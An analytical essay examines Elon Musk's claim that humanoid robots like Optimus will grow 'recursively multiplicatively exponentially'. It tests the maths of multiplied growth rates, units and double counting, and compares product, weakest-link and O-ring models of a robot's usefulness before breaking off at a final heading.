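# Whether robots that build robots can grow exponentially, and whether a humanoid's usefulness is a product of AI, chips and electromechanics

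## What is being claimed?

A humanoid robot has roughly the shape of a human body, with a head, a torso, two arms ending in hands, and usually two legs. Its makers choose that shape because people design doorways, tools and workbenches for human bodies, so the robot could in principle take over human work without anyone rebuilding the workplace. Tesla, the American carmaker, is developing a humanoid called Optimus, and Chinese firms such as Unitree already sell smaller ones. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that each robot will become more useful very quickly because several technologies inside it are improving at once, and that the number of robots will grow very quickly because robots will build robots.

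The idea of machines that make machines is much older than Optimus. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out that a machine would need two things to reproduce. It would need a constructor that assembles parts according to a description, and a copier that duplicates the description so that the offspring can reproduce too. His colleague Arthur Burks completed and published the work in 1966, after von Neumann's death. In 1980 a NASA study group drew up plans for a self-reproducing factory on the Moon.

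### The argument in Musk's words

Musk set out his version in February 2026 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in an interview with Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. He thought that AI without a body could at most do anything a person does at a computer, and that robots would remove this limit. In the transcript, published as *Elon Musk*, he calls Optimus "the infinite money glitch", and he agrees when Collison suggests that this is because Optimus robots can make more of themselves. He says humanoids will improve through "three things that are growing exponentially multiplied by each other recursively": digital intelligence, the capability of AI chips and electromechanical dexterity. A robot's usefulness, he says, is roughly the product of the three, and when robots start making robots, this becomes a "recursive multiplicative exponential".

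Digital intelligence here means the software that turns the robot's camera video into movement. Musk compares it with the software in Tesla's cars, which every second takes in 1.5 gigabytes of video and puts out 2 kilobytes of control commands. An AI chip is a processor that specialises in the enormous numbers of multiplications and additions such software needs. Optimus is to use the same Tesla chips as the cars. Electromechanical dexterity is how well the body moves and handles things, and it depends above all on the actuators, the units that move the joints. Each actuator combines a motor, gears, power electronics, sensors and controls, and a robot with capable hands needs dozens.

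A similar argument was circulating a month earlier. Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE competitions, and the investor Dave Blundin interviewed Musk at Tesla's Texas factory in December 2025 for the podcast *Moonshots*, which released the conversation on 6 January 2026. A written summary, Stellar Moments' *Elon Musk on AGI, the Singularity* (2026), describes the same three technologies improving simultaneously, with Optimus robots also building more Optimus robots. It credits Blundin with the label for this, "triple-exponential", so the idea may be partly his.

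### What "exponential" commits him to

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. It then also takes the same time to double however large it has become, and that time is its doubling time. Suppose there are 1,000 robots and their number doubles every year. There are 2,000 after one year, 4,000 after two, and 1,024,000 after ten. A factory that simply adds 1,000 robots a year would have brought the total to 11,000 by then. In symbols, a starting number N₀ with doubling time T becomes

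N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

after a time t.

The formula gives exponential growth for any doubling time T, but T determines how fast that growth is. If T is ten years, the same 1,000 robots become only 2,000 after a decade, which is still exponential growth, at about 7% a year. In the passage, Musk gives no growth rate for any of his three factors and no doubling time for the robots. He also gives no unit for dexterity or usefulness, so it is hard to say what doubling either would mean.

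Musk was more specific later in the year. Phillips (2026), in *Musk Said Robots Will Outproduce All Humans, Then Promised Austin 30,000 Jobs*, reports his forecast that a billion humanoids will outproduce all of humanity within a decade. If a million robots were already at work when the decade began, reaching a billion would take ten doublings, or one every year. Starting from ten thousand, the number would have to double about every seven months.

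### Two claims that can come apart

The phrase "recursive multiplicative exponential" runs together a claim about how good each robot is and a claim about how many robots there are. The total work that robots do in a year is, roughly,

W = N × U

where N is the number of robots and U the usefulness of each. The multiplicative model is a claim about U: it equals AI capability times chip capability times electromechanical dexterity. Recursive growth, in which the thing produced is also an input to producing more of it, is a claim about N.

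Suppose the multiplicative model is true but there is no recursion. Over some period the software, the chips and the dexterity each double, so a new robot is eight times as useful as one built at the start. But people build all the robots, in a factory that makes 10,000 a year, and every robot goes to work in a warehouse or a hospital. The number of robots grows linearly, by 10,000 a year, for as long as the factory runs, even though the robots have improved.

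In the reverse case, engineers freeze the design, so no robot is better than the last, but each does enough work in a year to add one more robot, using freely available materials and energy. The number of robots doubles every year while the usefulness of each stays the same. Von Neumann's automaton would be an example as long as it copied its description without error, but its offspring would inherit any change in the description, so a line of such machines could also improve. The number would double whether usefulness is a product of three factors, a sum of them, or entirely dependent on the worst part of the machine.

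Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar, argues for recursion without relying on Musk's formula. It describes rapid industrial growth in three stages: AI systems direct human workers, then autonomous factories replace the workers with robots, and eventually machines build things atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar expect the loop of machines building machines to start later and run more slowly than the loop of AI improving AI software, partly because a complex factory takes longer to build from scratch than an AI system takes to train.

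The two claims are connected. A robot has to be good enough at assembly work before it can help build another, so U partly determines when the loop can begin. A more useful robot also needs less time to do as much work as went into making it. But evidence for one claim does not carry over to the other. A long record of improving chips is relevant to the multiplicative model, and someone could accept all of it and still doubt that robots will ever wind their own motors.

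Musk says "recursively" before he has mentioned robots that make robots, so he may have meant that the factors improve one another. Later in the interview he describes AI running thousands of chip-design programs at once, until it can tell what a chip should look like without them. Better AI would then lead to better chips, which would in turn improve the AI. This recursion among the factors would need no robot labour and would not change the number of robots.

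### Musk's own qualifications

Collison's immediate worry was that labour is only one of the factors of production, so the money glitch is not quite infinite if land, copper or something else runs short. Musk conceded that it was not infinite, but replied that capturing a millionth of the sun's energy would mean an economy about 100,000 times the size of today's, give or take a factor of ten. Musk was estimating how large the economy could eventually get, whereas Collison had asked what might run out along the way. A 100,000-fold increase is about seventeen doublings, which would take seventeen years if the economy doubled every year and 170 if it doubled every ten. A copper shortage could slow growth from the first rate towards the second long before sunlight ran short. Musk had given an example of such a shortage earlier in the conversation, when he said that gas turbines for powering data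 centres are sold out through 2030 because only three companies in the world cast the blades and vanes.

He is also more careful about manufacturing than about robots in general. He told Patel and Collison that the output of a new product "always follows an S-curve", meaning that it starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. He expects the slow start to last longer than usual for Optimus, because Tesla has had to design almost every component itself and no supply chain exists for them. He thinks the third version of the robot can reach about a million units a year and that Tesla would want a fourth before attempting ten million. He did not give a date for either figure, and Tesla has been late before. It met its December 2017 target for the Model 3 in the summer of 2018 (Fortune, 2026).

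The number of robots can grow exponentially even if each production line's output follows an S-curve, but only if someone keeps opening new and larger lines before the old ones level off. Once a line reaches its ceiling of a million robots a year, it adds the same million every year, so the stock grows linearly. The step from Optimus 3 to Optimus 4 would be one such expansion. Whether the expansions continue depends on how much of the work robots can do in building the next factory.

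When Patel asked about competing with China, Musk said the three hard things about humanoid robots are real-world intelligence, the hand and manufacturing at scale. The first two correspond to AI and electromechanics, two of the factors he multiplies to get a robot's usefulness. Manufacturing replaces the third factor, chips, perhaps because Tesla already makes suitable ones for its cars. Musk considers the hand harder than all the other electromechanical parts combined. He said he had not seen even a demonstration robot with a great hand. He also said that Optimus will have one, then immediately said that it does.

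He has also qualified the chip factor. In the January interview, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, he said that moving from 3-nanometre to 2-nanometre chipmaking brings an improvement of about 10%, and spoke of diminishing returns. He added that a newer Tesla chip design could get ten times as much out of an existing 5-nanometre factory, so he attributes the gains more to design than to shrinking the circuits. A tenfold gain is a little over three doublings, but exponential growth would require another such gain every few years, and a single one does not show that designers can keep finding them.

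Training data for the intelligence factor is harder to collect with robots than it was with cars. Tesla collected driving data from millions of vehicles that customers were already driving, but Patel objected that nobody can deploy robots that do not yet work in order to learn from them. Musk called this an important limitation. He proposes an "Optimus Academy", in which at least 10,000 robots, and perhaps 20,000 to 30,000, would practise tasks in the real world while millions of simulated robots practise in software. Under this plan, Tesla would have to build many robots before it had one worth mass-producing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* that in October 2026 Musk was still short of training data and still wanted 10,000 to 20,000 robots for this purpose.

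Collison and Patel were discussing the third version of Optimus when Patel asked Musk what fraction of the human work at a Gigafactory, Tesla's name for its largest plants, it could take over. Musk said maybe 10–20%, maybe more, but he didn't know. At 20%, the same number of people could support 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much output. Any further increase would have to come from more people, other improvements in the plant, or robots that can do more. Musk then said that the number of cars and robots per worker will increase dramatically, which is hard to reconcile with a 25% gain unless he had later robots in mind.

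He added that Tesla's headcount would go up. Phillips's headline cites a promise of 30,000 new jobs in Austin, which Phillips thinks contradicts the forecast about a billion robots. Both can be true, since a company may well hire people to build the machines that later replace them. But under a plan to hire tens of thousands of people, making robots still takes a lot of human labour.

### Patel's objection

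Patel raised the main difficulty with Musk while discussing China. If skilled manufacturing labour determines who can build humanoids, then China, which has more of it, will build more humanoids, benefit from their labour sooner and keep the lead. More generally, he said, building a million Optimus robots already requires the manufacturing that the robots are supposed to make possible. Musk answered that one can close the recursive loop "pretty quickly", and when Collison asked whether a small number of robots would be enough, he said yes. He said production might then go to tens of millions a year, but did not explain how.

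The circle Patel describes is not vicious in itself, because people can build the early robots and hand tasks over as the robots become able to do them. Machine tools started this way. People made the first ones by hand, and machine tools have helped to make machine tools ever since. How much this helps Musk's case depends on what he means by closing the loop. If a hundred robots carrying parts along the Optimus line count, Tesla could perhaps close it soon, but the pace of production would hardly change. If he means that the supply of robots, rather than the supply of people, determines how fast new robots appear, then robots have to do most of the work that goes into a robot. Most of that work happens outside the final assembly plant, and it includes making the custom actuators and chips and refining the metals. Musk estimates that China refines roughly twice as much ore as the rest of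 the world combined. He told Patel that America needs more refineries and needs Optimus to build them.

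## How fast does a product of three growing factors grow?

In symbols, the multiplicative model of a single robot's usefulness is

U = A × C × E

where A is AI capability, C is chip capability and E is electromechanical dexterity. Suppose that all three grow exponentially, with doubling times T_A, T_C and T_E in years. After t years A has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T_A), and C and E have grown in the same way at their own rates. To multiply powers of the same number one adds the exponents, so

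U(t) = U₀ × 2^(rt), where r = 1/T_A + 1/T_C + 1/T_E

Usefulness doubles r times a year, where r is the sum of the three factors' doubling rates. If those rates are constant, so is r, and the product of the three exponentials is another exponential. Its doubling time, 1/r years, is shorter than any factor's, but it does not shrink over time.

Multiplying the factors therefore gives a higher growth rate, but not one that rises over time. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where exponential growth appears as a straight line, the product is a steeper straight line. Blundin's label "triple-exponential" could mislead, since a mathematician would use it for something like 2^(2^(2^t)), which grows far faster. For the growth rate of usefulness to rise, the growth rate of at least one factor has to rise. Feedback between the factors could cause that, but it would do so even if usefulness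 were not a product of them.

### A worked example

Davidson and Hadshar, writing for Forethought, give rough rates for all three factors. AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Robot technology, they think, doubles perhaps every one to four years. Take one year for algorithms, two for chips and, at the slow end of their range, four for robot hardware. Then

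r = 1/1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75 doublings a year

which is one doubling about every seven months. Ten years contain 17.5 doublings, and 2^17.5 is about 185,000.

Doublings per year can be added to find how fast the product grows, but annual percentages can't. Factors that double every one, two and four years grow by 100%, 41% and 19% a year, which sums to 160%. Their product grows by 236% a year, because 2 × 1.41 × 1.19 = 3.36.

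Over the decade, algorithms contribute a factor of 1,024, chips a factor of 32 and the robot's body a factor of less than 6. The slowest-growing factor contributes least to the growth rate. In this example, ten years without any progress on hands would remove only one in every seven doublings, which is surprising given Musk's view that the hand is the hardest part of the robot.

### What would 185,000 times as useful mean?

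Forethought estimates that a robot able to do every physical task as well as a person would be six times as productive as an average manual worker. Working day and night accounts for a factor of three, and having AI direct it as well as the best workers direct themselves accounts for a factor of two. If the robot of ten years from now reaches that level and is 185,000 times as useful as today's, then today's robot does about 1/31,000 of a worker's job, or about four minutes of work in a 2,000-hour working year.

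If today's robot can instead do a tenth of a worker's job, it must improve by a factor of 60 to match six workers. That takes just under six doublings, or about three and a half years at the rate in the example. By the end of the decade, one two-handed robot would be doing the work of 18,500 people. Six workers is not a strict ceiling, since a robot might do valuable things that no person can do. But faster computation would not make it much quicker at lifting a box, because its arm has to accelerate and stop whatever it carries.

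A more sensible reading is that part of the 185,000 represents more robots rather than a more useful robot. The chip rate in the example is performance per dollar, so a manufacturer can use the improvement to make a robot cheaper instead of smarter. Buyers then get more robots for the same money. That gain belongs in N, the number of robots, and anyone who also includes it in U counts it twice.

### When one factor levels off

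The product can still grow if one factor stops growing, because only that factor's term drops out of the sum. The table gives the result if a factor stops improving at the start of the decade.

| What stops improving | Doublings a year | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.75 | 7 months | 185,000 times |
| Robot hardware | 1.5 | 8 months | 33,000 times |
| Chips | 1.25 | 10 months | 5,800 times |
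| Algorithms | 0.75 | 16 months | 180 times |

A factor that follows an S-curve contributes a fixed number of doublings. If hands can become at most eight times as dexterous as they are now, dexterity adds three doublings in total, however long that takes. Once all three factors have reached their ceilings, usefulness stays at the product of those ceilings.

If usefulness is a product of the three factors, a stalled factor slows growth but does not reduce the proportional gain from improving the other two. A robot with a poor hand would become twice as useful each time its AI became twice as capable, however many times this happened. That is a strong assumption, and usefulness may instead depend mostly on the robot's worst part.

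### How fast is each factor improving?

Chips are the best measured of the three factors. Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on AI, used sales and prices for 24 AI chips to estimate how much performance the average dollar bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. After inflation, that amount rose by about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

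Three years is a short period for a trend that moves in jumps, but comparisons that go further back agree fairly well. Nvidia's GB300 chip gives about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 from 2016. That is 5.2 doublings in roughly nine years, or again one every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, an earlier study of graphics processors, found a doubling every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning and every 2.46 years for all the processors in its dataset. The two-year doubling time in the worked example is therefore reasonable.

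These figures are all for data centres, however. A robot carries its computer and runs it on a battery, so performance per watt matters as well as performance per dollar. The Epoch series also uses the peak speed on each chip's specification sheet, but actual speed also depends on factors such as how quickly the chip can fetch data from memory. In Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, an older compilation, memory capacity and bandwidth doubled only every four years. If a robot's software spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, the doubling time that applies to it could be closer to four years than two.

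How fast AI improves depends on whether one measures algorithms or finished systems. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of computation a system needs to reach a given level of performance. *Machine Learning Trends* puts progress in language-model algorithms at the equivalent of doubling computing power every 5 to 14 months. The example's doubling time of one year is within that range, but algorithms that move a robot's fingers may improve at a different rate from those that write text.

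METR, a non-profit, tests what finished AI systems can do on their own. It gives them tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long skilled people need for each one. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is expected to complete half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

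The falling doubling time probably reflects some real acceleration, but revising the set of tasks was enough to change the post-2023 figure from 165 days to 131. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. It also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, after it had published these doubling times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

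Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures, including METR's, for acceleration and found it in three. A jump to a faster steady rate in 2024, when reasoning models arrived (these work through a problem at length before they answer), fitted the data best, although some continuously accelerating curves fitted nearly as well. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so a model can be trained on huge numbers of attempts. Checking whether a robot has seated a connector properly is harder to automate, so the faster rate may not carry over to robots.

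Forethought's doubling time of one to four years for the robot's body is a guess. If it is one year instead of four, the combined rate in the example rises from 1.75 to 2.5 doublings a year, and growth over ten years rises from a factor of 185,000 to more than 33 million. Engineers can measure parts of the body's progress, such as an actuator's torque per kilogram, a battery's energy per kilogram, or a joint's price and how many hours it lasts. They would still have to decide how to combine these into a measure of dexterity, because a hand with twice the torque per kilogram is not obviously twice as dexterous.

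Prices give a hint of how much value for money has improved. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that Chinese makers of four-legged robots have cut prices by over 90% relative to the American firm Boston Dynamics, with entry-level models at about $1,600. A tenfold fall in price for the same machine would be 3.3 doublings in value for money. But the reported figure compares different machines from different makers, not the price of the same machine in different years.

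The number of robots that people buy also affects how fast prices fall. Forethought collected estimates showing that hardware costs halve each time production doubles 1 to 2.5 times, though it had no trustworthy figure for robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that production of four-legged robots doubles every 10 months, while production of robotic arms doubles about every eight years. If robots behave like other hardware, the cost of four-legged robots would halve every 10 to 25 months and the cost of arms every 8 to 20 years, a difference that a single rate for "robot hardware" hides. Because costs fall as production grows, E depends on how quickly N is growing, at least when E is measured by cost.

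The slowest doubling times in these ranges (14 months for algorithms, 2.3 years for chips and four years for hardware) give growth of about 44,000 times in a decade. The fastest (5 months, 1.4 years and one year) give about 2.4 trillion times. Small differences in rates compound into enormous differences in the result over ten years, so the 185,000 should not be taken as a forecast.

### The problem of units

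The AI factor poses a deeper difficulty because its growth is exponential on one scale and linear on another. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score for each AI model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which estimates the models' ability and the benchmarks' difficulty together on a single scale. Epoch AI finds that the best models' ECI scores have risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year.

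The two scales show much the same progress. According to Epoch AI's guide to the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon when the ECI launched. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days. This is close to METR's figure since 2023, but slower than its figure since 2024.

If both trends continued for another ten years, the ECI would rise from 150, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5, to 290, slightly less than double. The time horizon would double 28 times, growing by a factor of about 270 million. In the worked example, AI would therefore contribute less growth than any other factor if Musk's formula used the ECI, but nearly all of the growth if it used the time horizon.

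The ECI is the wrong thing to multiply because its scale has no true zero. Differences between scores are meaningful but ratios are not, just as the year 2000 was not twice as late as the year 1000. Epoch chose the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 130 and GPT-5 would score 150. If it had chosen 30 and 50 instead, the same ten years of progress would take the score from 50 to 190, and AI would seem to have nearly quadrupled.

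*BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates the difficulty of tasks from how AI models perform on them, helps explain how one kind of progress can produce both a line and an exponential. In a model of this type, the chance of success depends on the system's ability θ minus the task's difficulty b, and it is 50% when the two are equal. *BRIDGE* finds that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people need. If every k points of difficulty correspond to a doubling of that time, then the time horizon h of a system with ability θ is

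h = h₀ × 2^(θ/k)

where h₀ is the horizon at θ = 0. When ability rises by the same number of points every year, the horizon doubles at regular intervals. *BRIDGE* puts those intervals at about six months. Epoch does the conversion in reverse when it studies acceleration, by taking the logarithm of METR's horizons so that steady progress appears as a straight line.

Time does have a true zero, so one horizon can be twice another, but the system with the longer horizon is not necessarily twice as useful. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January table, against 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, and few people would pay 91 times as much for an hour of its work on that basis. Horizon is even less closely related to a robot's usefulness. Placing a part on an assembly line takes seconds, so a robot that can plan a two-hour job instead of a one-hour job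 may place no more parts, whereas going from 99% to 99.9% reliability could decide whether the factory can use it. METR does not report a horizon at 99% reliability, partly because that would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

For Musk's product to mean what he wants it to mean, each factor has to be in units proportional to usefulness. With the other two held fixed, doubling one factor has to double the work that the robot does. One could test this for chips by putting a chip twice as fast into the same robot, with the same software, and counting how many parts it sorts in an hour. Suppose it sorts 41% more. Usefulness then grows with the square root of chip speed, and the formula needs an exponent of one half on C. With an exponent for each factor, the formula and its growth rate become

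U = A^a × C^c × E^e

r = a/T_A + c/T_C + e/T_E

Growth is still exponential, but its speed depends heavily on the exponents. If all three are one half, the example's 1.75 doublings a year become 0.875, and the product grows about 430-fold in ten years instead of 185,000-fold. Musk's version sets all three to one, and he gives no measurement to support that.

One way around the problem is to measure usefulness directly. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends economic measures, such as what people are willing to pay, even though they arrive later and are harder to collect. For a robot, the equivalent would be its output per hour or the rent a factory pays for it. Tracking either over time would show whether U is growing exponentially without requiring an agreed unit for dexterity, though it would not show whether U is a product of three factors.

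### Counting the same progress twice

Even with suitable units, the factors could overlap, because better chips are one reason AI improves. Rahman notes in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that faster chips lowered the cost of computation and made large-scale AI training possible. METR's horizon and the ECI measure what finished systems can do, so they already include whatever the chips contributed. Multiplying either by chip performance counts that contribution twice.

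The size of the error depends on how much of AI's progress comes from chips. As an extreme case, suppose AI capability A is software quality S times chip capability C. The product A × C × E is then S × C² × E, which counts the same chip improvements twice. At the rates in the worked example, this double counting raises growth from 1.75 to 2.25 doublings a year, and the ten-year factor from 185,000 to 5.9 million, a 32-fold difference.

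The original example avoids most of this because its AI factor is algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying performance per unit of computation by computation per dollar makes sense, because the result shows how much more cheaply one can reach a given level of performance. But algorithmic efficiency is narrower than the digital intelligence Musk has in mind, and the two factors are not fully independent if researchers need more computing power to discover better algorithms.

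Chips in data centres train the AI, and the chip in the robot runs it. Musk could fairly argue that this justifies including both, but the two jobs would then need separate terms with separate growth rates, which a single factor C does not provide. The robot's chip is also useful only because of the AI it runs. A faster chip adds nothing by itself if the software already reacts quickly enough.

The AI trend also partly reflects rising spending. Epoch AI attributes large advances in AI performance to exponentially larger investments and inputs, and notes in its study of acceleration that the 2024 speed-up came as companies began to use much more computation to run their models. Musk's formula has no term for spending, but if spending grows more slowly, A will grow more slowly even if chips and algorithms improve as quickly as before.

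Software and dexterity overlap in the same way. Denain and Rivière point out that good software often makes up for limited hardware, citing Physical Intelligence, a robotics company whose robots perform high-precision tasks with only simple grippers. If we measure dexterity by the tasks a robot completes, multiplying it by software quality counts software improvements twice, once as software and once as dexterity.

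## Is a robot's usefulness a product of its parts or set by the weakest?

In the multiplicative model, a given percentage improvement in AI raises a robot's usefulness by the same percentage, however poor its hand is. The difficulty of buttoning a shirt with numb fingers gives some reason to doubt this, since thinking harder doesn't help much. Other ways of combining the parts give different answers. To compare them, take a robot that scores 100 for AI, 50 for chips and 5 for its hand, on scales that start at a true zero.

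### Four formulas

Multiplying the scores gives this robot a usefulness of 100 × 50 × 5 = 25,000. If only the AI's score doubles, to 200, usefulness doubles to 50,000. Doubling only the hand's score would have the same effect, even though the hand is by far the worst part.

In the weakest-link model, usefulness depends only on the scarcest input:

U = min(A, C, E)

The robot's usefulness is now 5, and it stays at 5 even if the AI becomes two or a thousand times better. Making the hand twice as good doubles usefulness, and further improvements to the hand keep raising it until the hand reaches 50, the same level as the chips. If this model is right, robots improve only as fast as their hands do, and Musk's other two exponentials, AI and chips, make no difference until the hands catch up.

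Economists have a more general formula that covers both cases and everything in between. It uses the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. With equal weight on each factor, it is

U = [(A^ρ + C^ρ + E^ρ) / 3]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

As σ falls towards 0, the factors become unable to replace one another, and the formula approaches the weakest-link model. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches the cube root of A × C × E, whose cube is Musk's product. When σ is above 1, the factors replace one another so well that the robot would be of some use even without a hand.

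At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the robot's usefulness is

U = 3 / (1/100 + 1/50 + 1/5) = 3 / 0.23 = 13.0

The hand accounts for 0.20 of the 0.23 and the AI for only 0.01. Doubling the AI halves that 0.01, which raises usefulness to 13.3. Perfect AI would remove the 0.01 and raise usefulness only to 13.6, so even if the AI improved exponentially forever, the robot would become less than 5% more useful. Any σ below 1 produces a ceiling, though it may be high. Musk therefore needs σ to be at least 1 if AI is to keep making robots more useful without limit while their hands stay the same.

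Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, proposed a formula for work in which one mistake can ruin everything. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the cold made one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunction. Kremer divides production into n tasks and gives each a quality q, the share of the product's maximum value that one can expect to survive the task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or a certain loss of 5% of its value. Leaving aside machinery, which Kremer includes separately, output is

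U = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is the output if every task goes perfectly.

This is a product too, but no q can exceed 1. If each of the robot's scores is the number of times a part works for each time it fails, the AI works 100 times out of 101, the chips 50 out of 51 and the hand 5 out of 6. The product is 0.81, so the robot achieves 81% of what a faultless one would. Doubling the AI's score roughly halves its failures but adds only 0.5% to usefulness, because the AI already rarely failed.

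The table shows how much more useful the robot becomes under each formula.

| Formula | AI doubles | AI improves without limit | Hand doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain product | +100% | no ceiling | +100% |
| General form, σ = 2 | +48% | no ceiling | +10% |
| General form, σ = 0.5 | +2% | +5% | +77% |
| Weakest link | 0 | 0 | +100% |
| O-ring | +0.5% | +1% | +9% |

Improving the robot's best part increases its usefulness most when parts can easily substitute for one another (σ = 2), but when substitution is hard (σ = 0.5), improving the worst part helps most.

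### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a task has 20 steps, such as finding a part, grasping it, turning it the right way up and pushing it into place. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds 0.95^20 = 36% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9% per step, 98%.

Going from 95% to 99% more than doubles the number of finished tasks. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 20% more, though it requires making a tenth as many mistakes, which is probably much harder. Any further improvement can add at most about 2%. So usefulness can rise steeply and then level off even when the factors multiply, and someone who measured only the steep part could easily mistake it for an exponential. Musk's description of robot software resembles this chain. He told Patel that the software compresses camera video in many stages to produce a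 movement, and has to get every stage right.

A defender of Musk could reply that more reliable robots can take on longer tasks. A robot that succeeds at 95% of steps has an even chance of finishing about 13 in a row. At 99% that rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9% to 693, with no upper limit as reliability approaches 100%. METR's time horizon for AI systems can keep doubling for the same reason, even while success at any particular task levels off. But how much this adds to a robot's usefulness depends on how much valuable work consists of hundreds of steps with no chance to correct a mistake, and much factory work repeats one short job all day.

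Kremer's assumption that quantity can't replace quality (two mediocre chefs don't add up to one good one) is often too strict for robots. Suppose the robot notices when it has missed a grasp and tries once more, again with a 95% chance of success. The step then fails only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, and the 20-step task succeeds 95% of the time instead of 36%, with the same hand. Noticing the mistake takes sensors and software, so better AI can make up for a clumsy hand unless the mistake does damage, such as knocking a glass to the floor.

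Kremer also shows that a skilled worker is worth most to a firm whose other workers are skilled, so good workers end up together. By the same reasoning, the robot maker with the best AI gains most from a better hand and should be willing to pay most for one. It would then be odd for a company to sell a robot with scores of 100, 50 and 5, because it would have moved engineers from the AI to the hand long before, although their work might not have improved the hand.

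### When a robot needs constant supervision

A robot's value to a buyer depends on how much supervision it needs as well as how much work it completes. Suppose a worker costs a factory $30 an hour and a robot does half as much work, so its output is worth $15 an hour. If each robot needs its own supervisor, also at $30 an hour, the factory loses $15 an hour before paying for the robot. If one person can supervise two robots, the factory breaks even. With ten robots per supervisor, it gains $12 an hour from each, and eliminating supervision would add only $3 more.

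Near the break-even point, a modest gain in reliability can make a robot worth buying, so sales could jump even though the technology had improved only slightly. But a robot's parts could also double in quality several times without making it worth buying, as long as it still needs someone standing next to it.

Musk seems to think humanoids had not yet passed this point in late 2025. According to a transcript by Shimabukuro (2025), he said in November that there were no useful humanoid robots yet, only "sort of gimmicks". If that was right, their usefulness to buyers was close to zero, and doubling zero gives zero. A product of three positive factors can't be zero, so a formula for what a buyer gets has to subtract something from the product, such as the cost of supervision.

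### Is the hand the weakest link?

A part can be hard to build, as Musk says the hand is, without limiting what the robot can do. He came closer to a weakest-link claim in a conversation with the investor Ron Baron, which The Singju Post transcribed. He said that dexterous tasks, such as turning a wrench or threading a needle, require a hand with the sensitivity, precision and degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) of a human hand. So for these tasks he thinks that no amount of AI makes up for a worse hand, which puts σ near zero. Tesla appears to be designing on that assumption, since Musk said that each of the robot's hands, with its forearm, has 50 actuators.

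Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum, doubts that today's humanoids will become dexterous. He set out his argument at length in September 2025 in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*, reports that he calls Musk's vision of humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking". Brooks has a stake in the question, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money.

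Brooks starts with the great successes of machine learning in speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each case, he says, the system learned from enormous amounts of data, but only after engineers had found a good way to prepare the raw signal. For speech, they could borrow from telephone engineers, who had already worked out which parts of the sound a listener needs. But nobody has developed a standard way to record touch, transmit it and play it back. Tesla and Figure, another American humanoid maker, train their robots on video of people working, which doesn't capture what those people feel. Brooks concludes that these companies are collecting the wrong data. If he is right, collecting more of it will not help.

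To show how much touch matters, he describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a person takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, the same person tries again after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, each of which has about 1,000 touch receptors. She fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

She still lights the match, which is hard to reconcile with a strict weakest-link model. Losing the feeling in her fingertips cut her speed to a quarter, not to zero, because she could still see, plan and feel forces in the rest of her hand. A product formula would give the same result if numbness made the hand a quarter as good. On a production line that allows ten seconds for the job, however, her 28 seconds would count as a failure. This is also only one person doing one task, so it can't settle which formula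 is right.

Brooks also notes that the standard industrial robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers, as it was in the 1960s. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but none strong and durable enough for industrial use. He doesn't expect mechanical parts to improve the way chips have. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him saying that today's machines are perhaps four times as large as they need to be for the objects they lift, which might eventually allow a fourfold fall in price. That would be two doublings in value for money in total. The prices of Chinese four-legged robots suggest that his estimate may be too pessimistic.

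### Or is it the data?

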